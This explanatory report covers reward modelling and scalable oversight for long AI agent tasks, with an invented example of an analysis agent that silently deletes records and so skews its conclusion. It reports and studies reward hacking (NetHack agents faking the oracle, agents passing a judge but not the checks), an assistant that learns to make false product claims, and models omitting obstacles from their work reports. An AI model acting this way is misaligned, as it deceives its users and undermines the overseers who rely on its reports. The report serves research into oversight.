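# Reward modelling for AI agents whose work is too long or complex for people to judge directly

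## Why people cannot judge long agent tasks directly

Reward modelling is a way to train AI systems on tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success. People give feedback on samples of a system's behaviour, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict that feedback. The reward model then scores the first system's behaviour during training, far more often than any person could. The method works best when a person can watch or read everything the system did, as with a short video game or a paragraph of text. It works less well when an AI system takes hundreds of steps in a software repository or a web browser, because the people giving feedback can't follow everything that happened.

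In this field, an agent is an AI system that acts over many steps in an environment, such as a repository, a browser or a simulated world. In each step, the agent takes an action, such as running a command, and the environment returns an observation, such as the command's output. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, with every action and observation in order. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which here is a trained model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A reward is a number that scores behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring in more reward, either on average or with later rewards counting for less.

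### A task with one bad step

In an invented example, a city asks an agent whether its job-training course helps people find work. The dataset covers 1,000 people who took the course and 1,000 who did not. The agent takes 300 steps to clean the data, analyse it and write a report. At step 60 it runs a command that deletes every record with a blank field, and it never mentions the deletion again.

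The deleted records belong to 300 people who left the course early and so never filled in the exit questionnaire. Only 60 of them found work. Of the 700 course-takers still in the table, 420 (60%) found work, compared with 500 of the 1,000 people (50%) in the comparison group, so the report concludes that the course works. With the 300 people included, the figure for the course falls to 480 in 1,000 (48%), which is below the comparison group's and no longer supports that conclusion.

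Everything from step 61 onwards may be flawless, with charts that match the table, correct arithmetic and clear prose. Step 60 doesn't look alarming to someone scrolling past it either, because analysts routinely drop incomplete records, often without harm. To see the problem, a reader has to stop at that command and check whose records it removed.

### Learning what to achieve, then how

Games suit reinforcement learning because they come with a score. Most other work has no score, and its objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants it done. Leike and colleagues, then mostly at the AI company DeepMind, proposed splitting the problem in two. A reward model learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent's policy to achieve it. Both are trained at the same time, so the user keeps giving feedback as the agent's behaviour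 changes.

Separating the reward model from the agent has practical advantages. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, and an agent may need weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game. No user could comment on every move, but a reward model needs feedback on only a sample. Developers can also examine the objective separately from the agent's skill at pursuing it, and can later use the same setup with a more capable agent.

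Leike and colleagues see a larger advantage in judging results: the user doesn't need to know how to do the task. A user who teaches by demonstration has to perform the task nearly as well as possible, and the agent seldom gets much better than its teacher. If the user only judges results, the algorithm has to work out which actions led to them (the credit assignment problem), so it can find solutions that no person would have suggested. Their example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose move 37 in one match turned the game in its favour.

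What form should the feedback take? Leike and colleagues report that people generally do poorly when they hand out numerical rewards directly. A common alternative is the preference comparison, a label that records which of two pieces of behaviour is better. To get from such labels to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. The reward model gives each step a score, and R(A) is the sum of the scores over trajectory A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then the logistic function of the difference between the two sums:

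P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose the scores add up to 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. The difference is 1.0, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that a person would choose A about 73% of the time. Equal sums would give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable. The correction is larger if the evaluator chose B than if they chose A, because the model had given B a probability of only 0.27.

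The formula depends only on the difference between the sums, so a comparison cannot establish that either trajectory was good. A choice between two attempts at the city's question also carries at most one bit of information, and the reward model has to use that to adjust its scores for 600 steps.

Suppose that the second attempt kept all the records and correctly reported that the course made no visible difference. An evaluator who reads only the two reports may well prefer the first, because it has a firm finding and a recommendation. If so, the reward model learns to give higher scores to trajectories like the first, which left out 300 people. Even if the training works correctly, it passes the evaluator's mistake on to the agent.

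### Two assumptions

Leike and colleagues base their proposal on two assumptions and say that its success is not guaranteed. They limit it to one agent and one user, and do not address whose preferences an agent should serve.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* first assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. It argues that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples. It also gives a short proof that if any histories count as behaving well, some reward function leads an ideal agent to produce them. That function gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to the set of good histories. The proof is correct but establishes very little, as the paper more or less concedes,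 because a reward function can exist even if a reward model cannot represent it or learn it from an affordable number of labels.

The second assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, in that it may take less labour or fewer insights. Peer review is one of their examples, since referees can often assess papers they could not have written. They also borrow an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but anyone given such a trip can check it quickly. Most computer scientists believe this gap between finding and checking is real for a large class of problems.

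The analogy supports the assumption for tasks like the round trip, which contains all the evidence needed to check it. The evidence against the city's report is outside the report, in the raw data and at step 60, so an evaluator who wanted to be sure would have to redo much of the analysis.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that checking an answer may be no easier than finding it when the outcome is very simple, as with a yes-or-no question. Whether a course helps people find work is one such question. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But this only works if the explanation includes whatever would change the evaluator's mind, and the agent's report leaves out the deletion.

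There is some evidence that current models write reports with gaps of this kind. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes a summary from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, which describes the two new models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. That finding concerns obstacles the models had noticed. An agent that treats the deletion as routine housekeeping has no obstacle to report, so the reader of its report doesn't learn of the deletion either.

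### Where unaided judgement fails

Leike and colleagues list several reasons why a person may be unable to evaluate an outcome directly. The domain may be extremely technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein. It may have too many dimensions to take in, like the internal activations of a neural network, or be unfamiliar. The effects may also be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate reliably without help. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler evaluation tasks help people judge the next, more capable agent.

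Little on the list applies to the city's task. A competent statistician would find nothing unfamiliar in the work. Delay does apply, because the city might learn the truth only after it had paid for another year of courses, much too late for the answer to serve as a training signal. But the main obstacle is length. The list omits it, even though the paper's own example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel, which the user would have to read in full to judge.

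If a careful reader spends two minutes on each step, reading a 300-step trajectory takes ten hours and comparing two takes twenty. A thousand comparisons would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Nobody reads with even attention for ten hours, and at this pace step 60 gets the same two minutes as the steps that list the files in a folder.

### How long the tasks have become

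The best-known measure of task length, used by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is how long human experts take to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set.

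METR has since added much longer tasks. Its newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. According to the news outlet The Information, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

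Knowing that a task would take a person a week gives a fair indication of how much there is to check, although it doesn't give the number of steps and an agent may finish much faster. Human working time is a poorer guide to how quickly agents will move on to longer tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from tasks that take people 3 minutes to ones that take 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

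Sceptics argue that the headline figures overstate what agents can do. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, stresses that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph he was discussing covered only software tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. The equivalent benchmark estimates are, by his estimate, 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

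If the sceptics are right, agents are less useful than the charts suggest, but evaluating their work is harder. An agent working at its 50% horizon fails half its tasks, and an evaluator has to identify which ones. According to Naam's figures, agents inside the two companies fail more than one time in five on tasks longer than about 15 minutes. People could read the full record of a short task, but longer tasks fail more often and leave records that people are less likely to be able to read in full.

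METR's measure also favours tasks that need the least human judgement. Lee notes that its tasks, like those of most benchmarks, were well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas people in a real workplace may disagree about whether a job was done well even after it is finished. Reinforcement learning has a similar bias. It has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to MIT Technology Review's coverage of the November report, as summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

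The same coverage describes two of the judgement-heavy tasks that METR tried. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second result matters here because having a model do the judging is the obvious way to spare human readers. Judging philosophical arguments is very different from checking data analysis, so the result does not settle whether a model would catch the problem at step 60, but it is a reason to test a model's judgement before relying on it.

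Developers who want to train an agent on tasks like the city's therefore start by choosing what people will judge, and when, and shortening the record to something a person can read. They give the evaluator help from other models and write down what counts as success. They use all this to build a judge, meaning any model that evaluates a trajectory, and divide its verdict among the trajectory's steps. Once they have tested the judge, they train the agent against it and watch for reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

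## Choosing what people judge, and when

Nobody will read 300 steps for every label, so a developer has to decide which part of the work an evaluator sees. It might be a few seconds of behaviour, a finished attempt, a single step, or the eventual consequences. This decision matters because the reward model can't learn about anything that every evaluator missed. Researchers developed most of the methods for robots and games, where a glance at the screen usually shows how the agent is doing. The city's job-training analysis is a harder test of these methods because the agent didn't mention the deletion it made at step 60.

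### Short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. The evaluator picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not be compared, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers trained the reward model on these answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the summed scores for each clip, and assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

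The method needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per experiment, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the task's true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a good deal on most of them and equalled or beat ordinary training on some. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

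Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. They found that longer clips improved the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time people took grew in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this happened. On the game Qbert, the agent still never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

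They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that nobody had judged. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. The researchers therefore asked for comparisons throughout training, but less often as it went on.

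A clip from the city's analysis might be five consecutive steps. Of the 296 possible clips, 5 include step 60, so a random draw would include it about once in 60 tries. An evaluator who got one of those clips would see the agent drop incomplete records and move on, and might well prefer it to a clip of the agent fumbling with a file path. Comparing clips works for a walking robot because a stumble looks bad as it happens, but here the harm comes 240 steps later, in a percentage that the clip doesn't show.

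Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to judge the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, rather than choosing clips purely at random. On some tasks this made the results worse. This method would not help the city if all the models had learned that dropping incomplete records is routine, because they would then agree about step 60.

Simulated robots are still a standard test for this kind of learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) compares algorithms that use learned preference models on 11 simulated robot tasks. Such results are little evidence of how well these algorithms would work for office work, where good and bad behaviour can look the same for hours.

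### Whole trajectories

An evaluator who sees the entire attempt can in principle find anything in it, but each comparison then takes the twenty hours of reading calculated earlier.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, describes a different difficulty, which is comparing whole sessions. People talked to agents in a simulated 3D house for five minutes at a time and set them tasks such as putting a tissue roll in the bath. Two sessions could differ in their rooms, conversations and tasks, so it made little sense to ask which was better. Starting both from the same position does not solve this, because long interactions soon diverge.

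Two attempts at the city's question are easier to compare because they use the same dataset and end in the same kind of report. The evaluator would probably read only the two reports and give an outcome label, which judges the end result alone. This would take minutes instead of hours, but the evaluator wouldn't see step 60.

### Progress within one attempt

Two moments in the same attempt are often easier to compare than two separate attempts. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) used this to train a robot arm to lift and stack objects. An annotator moved the cursor along a video of the arm and drew a curve whose height, between 0 and 1, showed how close the arm was to finishing the task. Annotators gave the top value only to frames in which the arm had succeeded. One person could label hundreds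 of frames a minute this way.

Annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others, but not on how high to draw the curve, so the researchers trained the reward model mainly on the order of frames. If the sketch put one frame more than 0.2 above another, the model had to score it at least 0.1 higher. A separate rule pushed successful frames above 0.9 and the rest below 0.7. The trained model then scored every recording in the robots' archive, over 400 hours of video, much of it made for other tasks. A fixed amount of sketching thus produced rewards for far more behaviour than anyone had watched for that task.

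Policies learned undesired behaviours to which the early reward models gave high rewards. An annotator then sketched rewards for some of those episodes so that the researchers could retrain the model. They typically did this two or three times per task. Cabi and colleagues also say that sketching doesn't suit tasks where speed matters, or cyclical tasks such as walking, in which no moment is clearly further on than the last. Researchers have also used sketching to study safety. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), people sketched rewards from −10 to 10 while watching an agent look for apples and try to avoid a hazard, such as the edge of a platform.

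The Interactive Agents Team had raters watch recorded five-minute episodes from the agent's viewpoint and click wherever the agent had clearly made progress or clearly gone wrong. The raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode, and most episodes had one rater.

To learn from these marks, the team developed the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to two moments of one episode. It uses a learned utility, U(t), to score everything that has happened up to time t. Training raises the predicted probability that a person prefers the later moment if all the marks between the two are positive, and lowers it if they are all negative. The team left out pairs of moments with mixed marks between them. The reward for each step is the change in utility, U(t+1) − U(t).

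Suppose the utility is 0 at the start, rises to 1.0 when the agent picks up the tissue roll, falls to 0.4 when it drops the roll, returns to 1.0 when it picks the roll up again, and reaches 2.0 when the roll is in the bath. The rewards are +1.0, −0.6, +0.6 and +1.0. They add up to 2.0, the difference between the final and starting utility. The agent can't collect extra reward by repeatedly dropping and retrieving the roll, as long as the model gives the same utility whenever the agent is holding the roll.

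The agents trained on this reward and on imitation of people succeeded in live sessions with people at 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, they succeeded about twice as often as agents trained on imitation alone. Agents that the team trained on the scripted tests' own rewards did well on those tests but struggled with real people, which is a good argument for using human marks when the goal is to satisfy a person. An important limitation is that the training replayed recordings of people giving instructions, so the recorded person could not respond to anything new the agent did.

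For the city's analysis, both methods depend on what the annotator takes for progress. A cleaned table looks like progress, so the sketched curve would rise through the deletion at step 60. The marks could also reward the deletion, even if nobody marks that step. If a rater gives a positive mark at step 50, when the data loads, and another at step 75, when the first table appears, the model learns that the situation after step 75 is better than the one before step 50, and the steps in between, including the deletion, share the reward. A rater who stopped at step 60 could give that step a negative mark, which a verdict on the report can't do, but the team asked for conspicuous errors and the deletion isn't one.

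### Single steps against final answers

An outcome reward is based on the end result, and a process reward is based on the individual steps or on how the work was done. In mathematics, researchers could compare the two directly. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes the best-known comparison, by Lightman and colleagues in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A language model wrote solutions to maths problems, and a second model learned to judge which were correct. One version of this judge learned from outcome labels, which a program produced by checking the final answer. Another learned from step labels, which a person produced by marking each line of reasoning as right or wrong. The judge trained on step labels improved performance by about 8% over the one trained on outcome labels.

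Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues both argued that step labels, unlike a final verdict, show where a solution went wrong and reveal when it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In training, an outcome reward encourages that faulty reasoning along with the answer.

The drawback of this design is labour, because a person had to label every line, whereas a program can check millions of final answers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks regulatory compliance in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Someone (or another model) has to label each step instead of giving one final verdict. The city's analysis would need 300 labels.

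A step of data analysis also differs in kind from a line of algebra. A competent reader can tell from the page whether a line of algebra follows from the lines above it. The command at step 60 is valid code and common practice, but to learn whose records it removed, the labeller has to run a query that the agent never ran. A labeller who doesn't run it will mark the step as correct, and the reward model will then be trained on a label that explicitly endorses the deletion. Such failures show up later as trajectories in which every step has approval but the conclusion is wrong.

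### Does theory favour step labels?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard conditions, learning from outcomes over long trajectories is much less difficult than many researchers had assumed. They had expected it to be very hard because one number has to account for so many steps.

They start with trajectories collected by one fixed policy, each labelled only with its total reward. The learner looks for a function that scores every step so that the scores add up, as nearly as possible, to the known totals. It then uses these scores as if people had labelled the steps. For any new policy, the gap between its true average reward and the average reward the learned scores predict is, with high probability, at most a constant times

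H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of labelled trajectories, N the number of reward functions the learner chooses from, and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. For every action in every situation, take how often the new policy ends up doing it and divide by how often the old policy did. C is the largest of these ratios.

C is measured at individual steps rather than over whole trajectories. Suppose a task has 300 steps with two possible actions at each, and earlier actions don't affect the situation at later steps. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first action. At each step the new policy takes that action twice as often as the old one, so C is 2. But the old policy would produce the new policy's full sequence of actions only once in 2^300 (about 10^90) attempts, so an analysis that compared whole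 trajectories would need an impossible amount of data.

Covering the steps is enough if many trajectories pass through the same situation and what happens next depends only on that situation. The data will then contain many combinations of first and second halves. If a learner overrates the first half of one trajectory and underrates the second by the same amount, the total for that trajectory will be right. But the errors won't cancel when those halves appear in other combinations, so they can be detected from the totals there.

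Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference comparisons between whole trajectories, but the bound then grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards. They conclude that if step labels do better in experiments, the cause is probably a weakness in the training algorithms rather than a lack of information in outcome labels.

This is a strong result, but several of its conditions fail for the agents discussed here. It covers a fixed dataset, and the paper leaves training on fresh attempts to future work. It also leaves out factors that grow as a power of the length H. Going from 30 steps to 300 makes H^(3/2) about 32 times larger, so the same guarantee requires a thousand times as many trajectories. The true reward must also be a sum of step scores and must be among the functions the learner considers.

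The coverage condition causes the most trouble because a language-model agent usually chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. If its situation at step 200 includes the previous 199 steps, hardly any two trajectories pass through the same situation, so halves of different trajectories can't be recombined. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model treats each new word as an action, coverage of steps amounts to coverage of whole trajectories, and C can become extremely large again.

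The theorem also assumes that the totals are right or, for comparisons, that people's choices follow the true reward with only random error. If evaluators regularly prefer the report from the run with the deletion, their error isn't random, and with more labels the reward model only learns their mistake more precisely. Step labels can help here because they require someone to look at step 60, a benefit the theorem doesn't cover. That person may still not recognise the problem.

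### Judging after the results are in

Evaluators who rate advice when they receive it are rating their own prediction of how things will turn out, and the advice itself can make that prediction too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators the consequences before they give feedback. Waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes unethical, so their method, hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user would do and what would follow.

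The simulation does not have to be perfect, but it is important that its facts don't come from the advice. For example, a shopping assistant might falsely claim that a television has 8K resolution. If the simulator uses the product's real description, the simulated buyer finds out after the purchase that the claim was false, and the assistant gains nothing from it.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly on a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. They scored the customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the customer's requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. When they trained the assistant on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true benefit fell. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had a feature that neither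 had. A language model played the evaluator and gave all the preference labels in these experiments.

The researchers tested the results with 200 people, assigning each to an assistant trained either on immediate feedback or with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

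| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

In the first row, people rated the two assistants about the same at the end of the conversation, so no amount of their immediate feedback would have favoured the honest one. The test was easy in one respect, because each product had a fixed list of features and one feature determined whether the purchase was a mistake.

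No such list exists for the city. To simulate the consequences of funding the course for another year, a model would have to know whether the course works, which is what the agent was supposed to find out. If the model took the answer from the agent's report, the simulated year would go well even if the course doesn't work. The city could instead get real hindsight by training the agent on past courses whose results are known. The agent might still learn to get good results by means nobody wants, so some researchers prefer to reward actions that an overseer approves in advance.

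### Where judgement pays off

An evaluator who can look at only a few steps has to choose which ones. Some evidence on how to choose comes from coding agents, although the evaluators were models rather than people. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent based on the language model MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 software problems. The agent solved 75.5% on its own. The researchers then had it propose five alternative actions at a step and let a judge, here the same model, choose which to carry out.

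Judging every step raised the success rate to 76.0%, at 2.32 times the original cost. Judging only every fifth step gave a rate of 75.0%. The best result, 76.6%, came from judging only the steps where the agent was finishing up, which made up 4% of all steps. This took 1.29 times the original cost, not counting the cost of identifying those steps.

The differences are small. A gain of 1.1 percentage points is five or six problems out of 500, each setting had a single run, and the baseline varied by about 1.4 points between runs. Zou and colleagues treat the experiment as preliminary. They then trained a small judge that scores each proposed action and triggers a request for alternatives only when the score is low. Over repeated runs, it raised the success rate from 75.47% to 77.20% while intervening in 3.43% of steps, at 1.09 times the cost. The experiments show fairly clearly that judging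 every step was a poor use of money.

In all of this, the judge selects among actions at run time, and the agent's policy doesn't change. Nobody has shown here that training on human labels of closing steps would produce a better agent. In the city example, a reviewer who looked only at the last few steps would see charts and prose, and would approve them unless the review included a count of people. The data began with 2,000 people and the final table has 1,700. Comparing those counts at step 300 would take seconds and lead the reviewer back to step 60.

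### A short guide to the choice

Clips make sense when people can see quality as it happens, as with movement. For physical tasks with a clear goal, sketches and marks give more information per minute of watching, but they are poorly suited to work where a serious mistake can look like progress.

When a program can reliably confirm the result, developers should collect outcome labels in bulk and have people check the attempts that passed for right answers reached the wrong way. If the result is known only much later, old cases with known results are more useful than opinions about new ones. In either case, labelling has to continue during training, because the agent will start doing things that nobody has judged yet.

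Step labels are expensive, so developers should ration them. The best steps to label are those that discard information or can't be undone, such as deleting records, overwriting files, excluding cases or sending messages. A program can find many of these steps without understanding the task, for example by counting the rows in a table before and after each command. In the city's analysis, this check would have flagged step 60, and a person could then have spent the two minutes finding out who the 300 people were.

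## Shortening the record of a trajectory

A reviewer can see from a row count that the table shrank at step 60. To decide whether that mattered, the reviewer also needs to know what the city asked, what the agent did with the table afterwards and what it wrote in its report, which means going through 300 steps. Developers therefore give the evaluator a shorter version of the trajectory, such as captions, a running summary, a timeline or an index to the original. This also helps when the evaluator is a language model, as it often is, because models judge less accurately as their input grows.

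### Captions from the environment

Some environments already produce captions. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used them to train agents on NetHack, a difficult dungeon-exploration game. The game displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, for example when a door opens or a monster dies. The researchers collected messages from games that an agent had played at many stages of its training, to include both weak and competent play. They then gave pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose the better one or neither. They trained a small reward model on these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, with one score per message instead of a sum over a trajectory. The reward model could then score any message a new agent triggered, without further use of Llama 2.

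Klissarov and colleagues set low scores to zero because Llama 2's choices were noisy. They also reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game, so that an agent couldn't do well by repeating one event.

No person compared any messages. Human judgement influenced the reward only through the prompt, which included a few hints about good play, and through the human writing and preferences that Meta had used to train Llama 2. Yet agents trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself. One likely reason is that agents receive this reward as soon as they do something useful, such as opening a door, although the discovery behind it may come much later.

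One task in the game gave a reward for finding the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. When the researchers combined this reward with the reward from the captions, agents succeeded in about 30% of games but almost never went past the first level. They learned to kill a particular monster, eat its corpse to start hallucinating, and then stay near another monster without attacking until it looked like the oracle. The task's software checked only what a nearby character looked like, so it marked the task complete. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. When the researchers slightly reworded Llama 2's prompt, the agents went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle instead.

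Captions of this kind omit whatever the environment doesn't report. Many data tools delete rows without printing anything, so step 60 might have no caption. If the tool did print "300 rows removed", a model would probably still rank that message above an error message, since neither would show whose rows they were.

### A summary rewritten at every step

If the environment provides no captions, a model can write its own account of the trajectory. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, did this for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web, where each search can return pages of irrelevant text. PRInTS is a small language model with two jobs. It scores the step that an agent proposes to take next, by estimating how much the step raises the chance of a correct answer. It also keeps a summary of the trajectory, which it rewrites at every step:

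h(t) = f(q, h(t−1), o(t−1), s(t), a(t))

Here q is the question, h(t−1) is the previous summary, and o(t−1) is the latest response from a tool such as a search engine. The agent's current reasoning is s(t) and its next tool call is a(t). The scorer reads only these five things, so its input doesn't keep growing with the trajectory. In the experiments, the agent proposed four options for each step and carried out the one with the highest score. Lee and colleagues did not train the agent on these scores.

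A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the summaries that PRInTS learned to imitate. It also produced the scores by attempting questions with known answers many times from different points, so no person judged any of the steps.

The researchers then varied what the scorer could read about earlier steps. The agent, also based on Qwen3-32B, answered questions from two test sets with the following average accuracy:

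| Scorer's view of earlier steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last step | 42.2% |
| Last two steps | 44.1% |
| Last four steps | 39.9% |
| Full record | 39.5% |
| Running summary | 47.2% |

Scoring from the full record gave the worst of the five results. Scoring from the summary worked best on average, although using the last two steps did slightly better on one of the two test sets (61.0% against 58.7%). The comparison may favour the summary if the scorer learned to score mainly from summaries.

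This method's weakness is that each rewrite starts from the previous summary, so a detail dropped once is gone unless the agent happens to mention it again. If each rewrite keeps a given detail 99% of the time, the chance that it is still there after 240 rewrites is 0.99^240, or about 9%.

In the city's analysis, PRInTS would receive the deletion command at step 60 and its output at step 61. It is most likely to detect the problem at those steps. By the time the agent writes its report, the line "removed 300 records with blank fields" may have been shortened to "cleaned the data", leaving the scorer with no other record of the deletion.

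### A timeline with the originals within reach

Unlike the reader of a running summary, the judge in *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can go back to the original trajectory. It evaluates agents that operate a computer through its screen, so the trajectory is a long series of screenshots and actions. The design avoids giving the judge all the screenshots at once because, in a test with another judge, adding more screenshots from the same trajectory made that judge accept more failed attempts, even though the decisive screenshot was always included.

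SeekJudge has four components, which the paper calls agents. All four run on one model with 9 billion parameters:

- Condense compares the screenshots before and after an action and describes the change in a few lines.
- Ground identifies what the action hit, such as the button at the coordinates of a click.
- Seek reads the timeline that Condense and Ground have written. If the timeline isn't enough for a verdict, Seek picks one screenshot and writes a question about it.
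- Analyze answers that question from that one screenshot.

Seek and Analyze can go back and forth for up to eight rounds. Seek then gives the trajectory seven scores, including one for how much of the task is complete and one for how reliable the evidence of success is. It also puts every step into one of nine classes. A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one. The reward for the trajectory is this combined score plus twice the average step score.

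People had a small part in building the judge. One person labelled about 20 trajectories, which the researchers used to tune the prompt that defines success, and a human-written rubric assigns a score to each class of step. The 9-billion-parameter model learned from examples produced by larger models.

Wan and colleagues then used SeekJudge to train agents, which gives better evidence for reward modelling than testing the judge alone. They trained two agents separately on tasks in a web browser, presentation software and an operating system. For comparison, they also trained the agents on the benchmark's own rules, which are programs that check the final state of the computer. They then used the same rules to measure success on new tasks. The first agent's average success rate was 28.0% when trained with SeekJudge and 22.9% when trained on the rules, and the second agent's was 31.6% and 30.2%.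 The average advantage of 3.3 percentage points is nearly three times its standard error. However, the second agent did worse with SeekJudge on the operating-system tasks (24.2% against 26.7%).

SeekJudge may have beaten the rules on their own test because it gives partial credit, while the rules only pass or fail an attempt. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one setting SeekJudge also did better than the rules when it gave only pass or fail verdicts. The rules also had some influence on SeekJudge's reward, because the statistical model that combined the seven scores had learned from about 1,000 attempts that the rules had labelled. In the one setting where the researchers replaced this model with a version fitted on other data, SeekJudge still beat the rules by 6.1 points.

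The agents learned some behaviour that passed the judge but not the rules. For the second agent, the pass rate on training tasks rose by 13.7 points according to SeekJudge but by 9.5 according to the rules. The gap was much wider with an earlier judge, CUAJudge, which measured a gain of 30.1 points where the rules measured 5.1.

A version of SeekJudge that read commands and outputs instead of screenshots would help with the city's analysis only if Seek looked up the command at step 60. Condense would describe that step without access to later ones, perhaps as "removed incomplete rows; 1,700 remain", and little in a timeline full of ordinary data cleaning would prompt Seek to check it. On a benchmark that the researchers built from hard cases, SeekJudge found only about a third of the steps that people had marked as wrong.

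Even if it did catch step 60, the step scores would hardly change the reward. The reward uses their average, so one step in 300 can change it by at most 2/300, or 0.7%, of the range of step scores. A larger penalty would have to come from the score for the whole trajectory.

### Evidence in its original words

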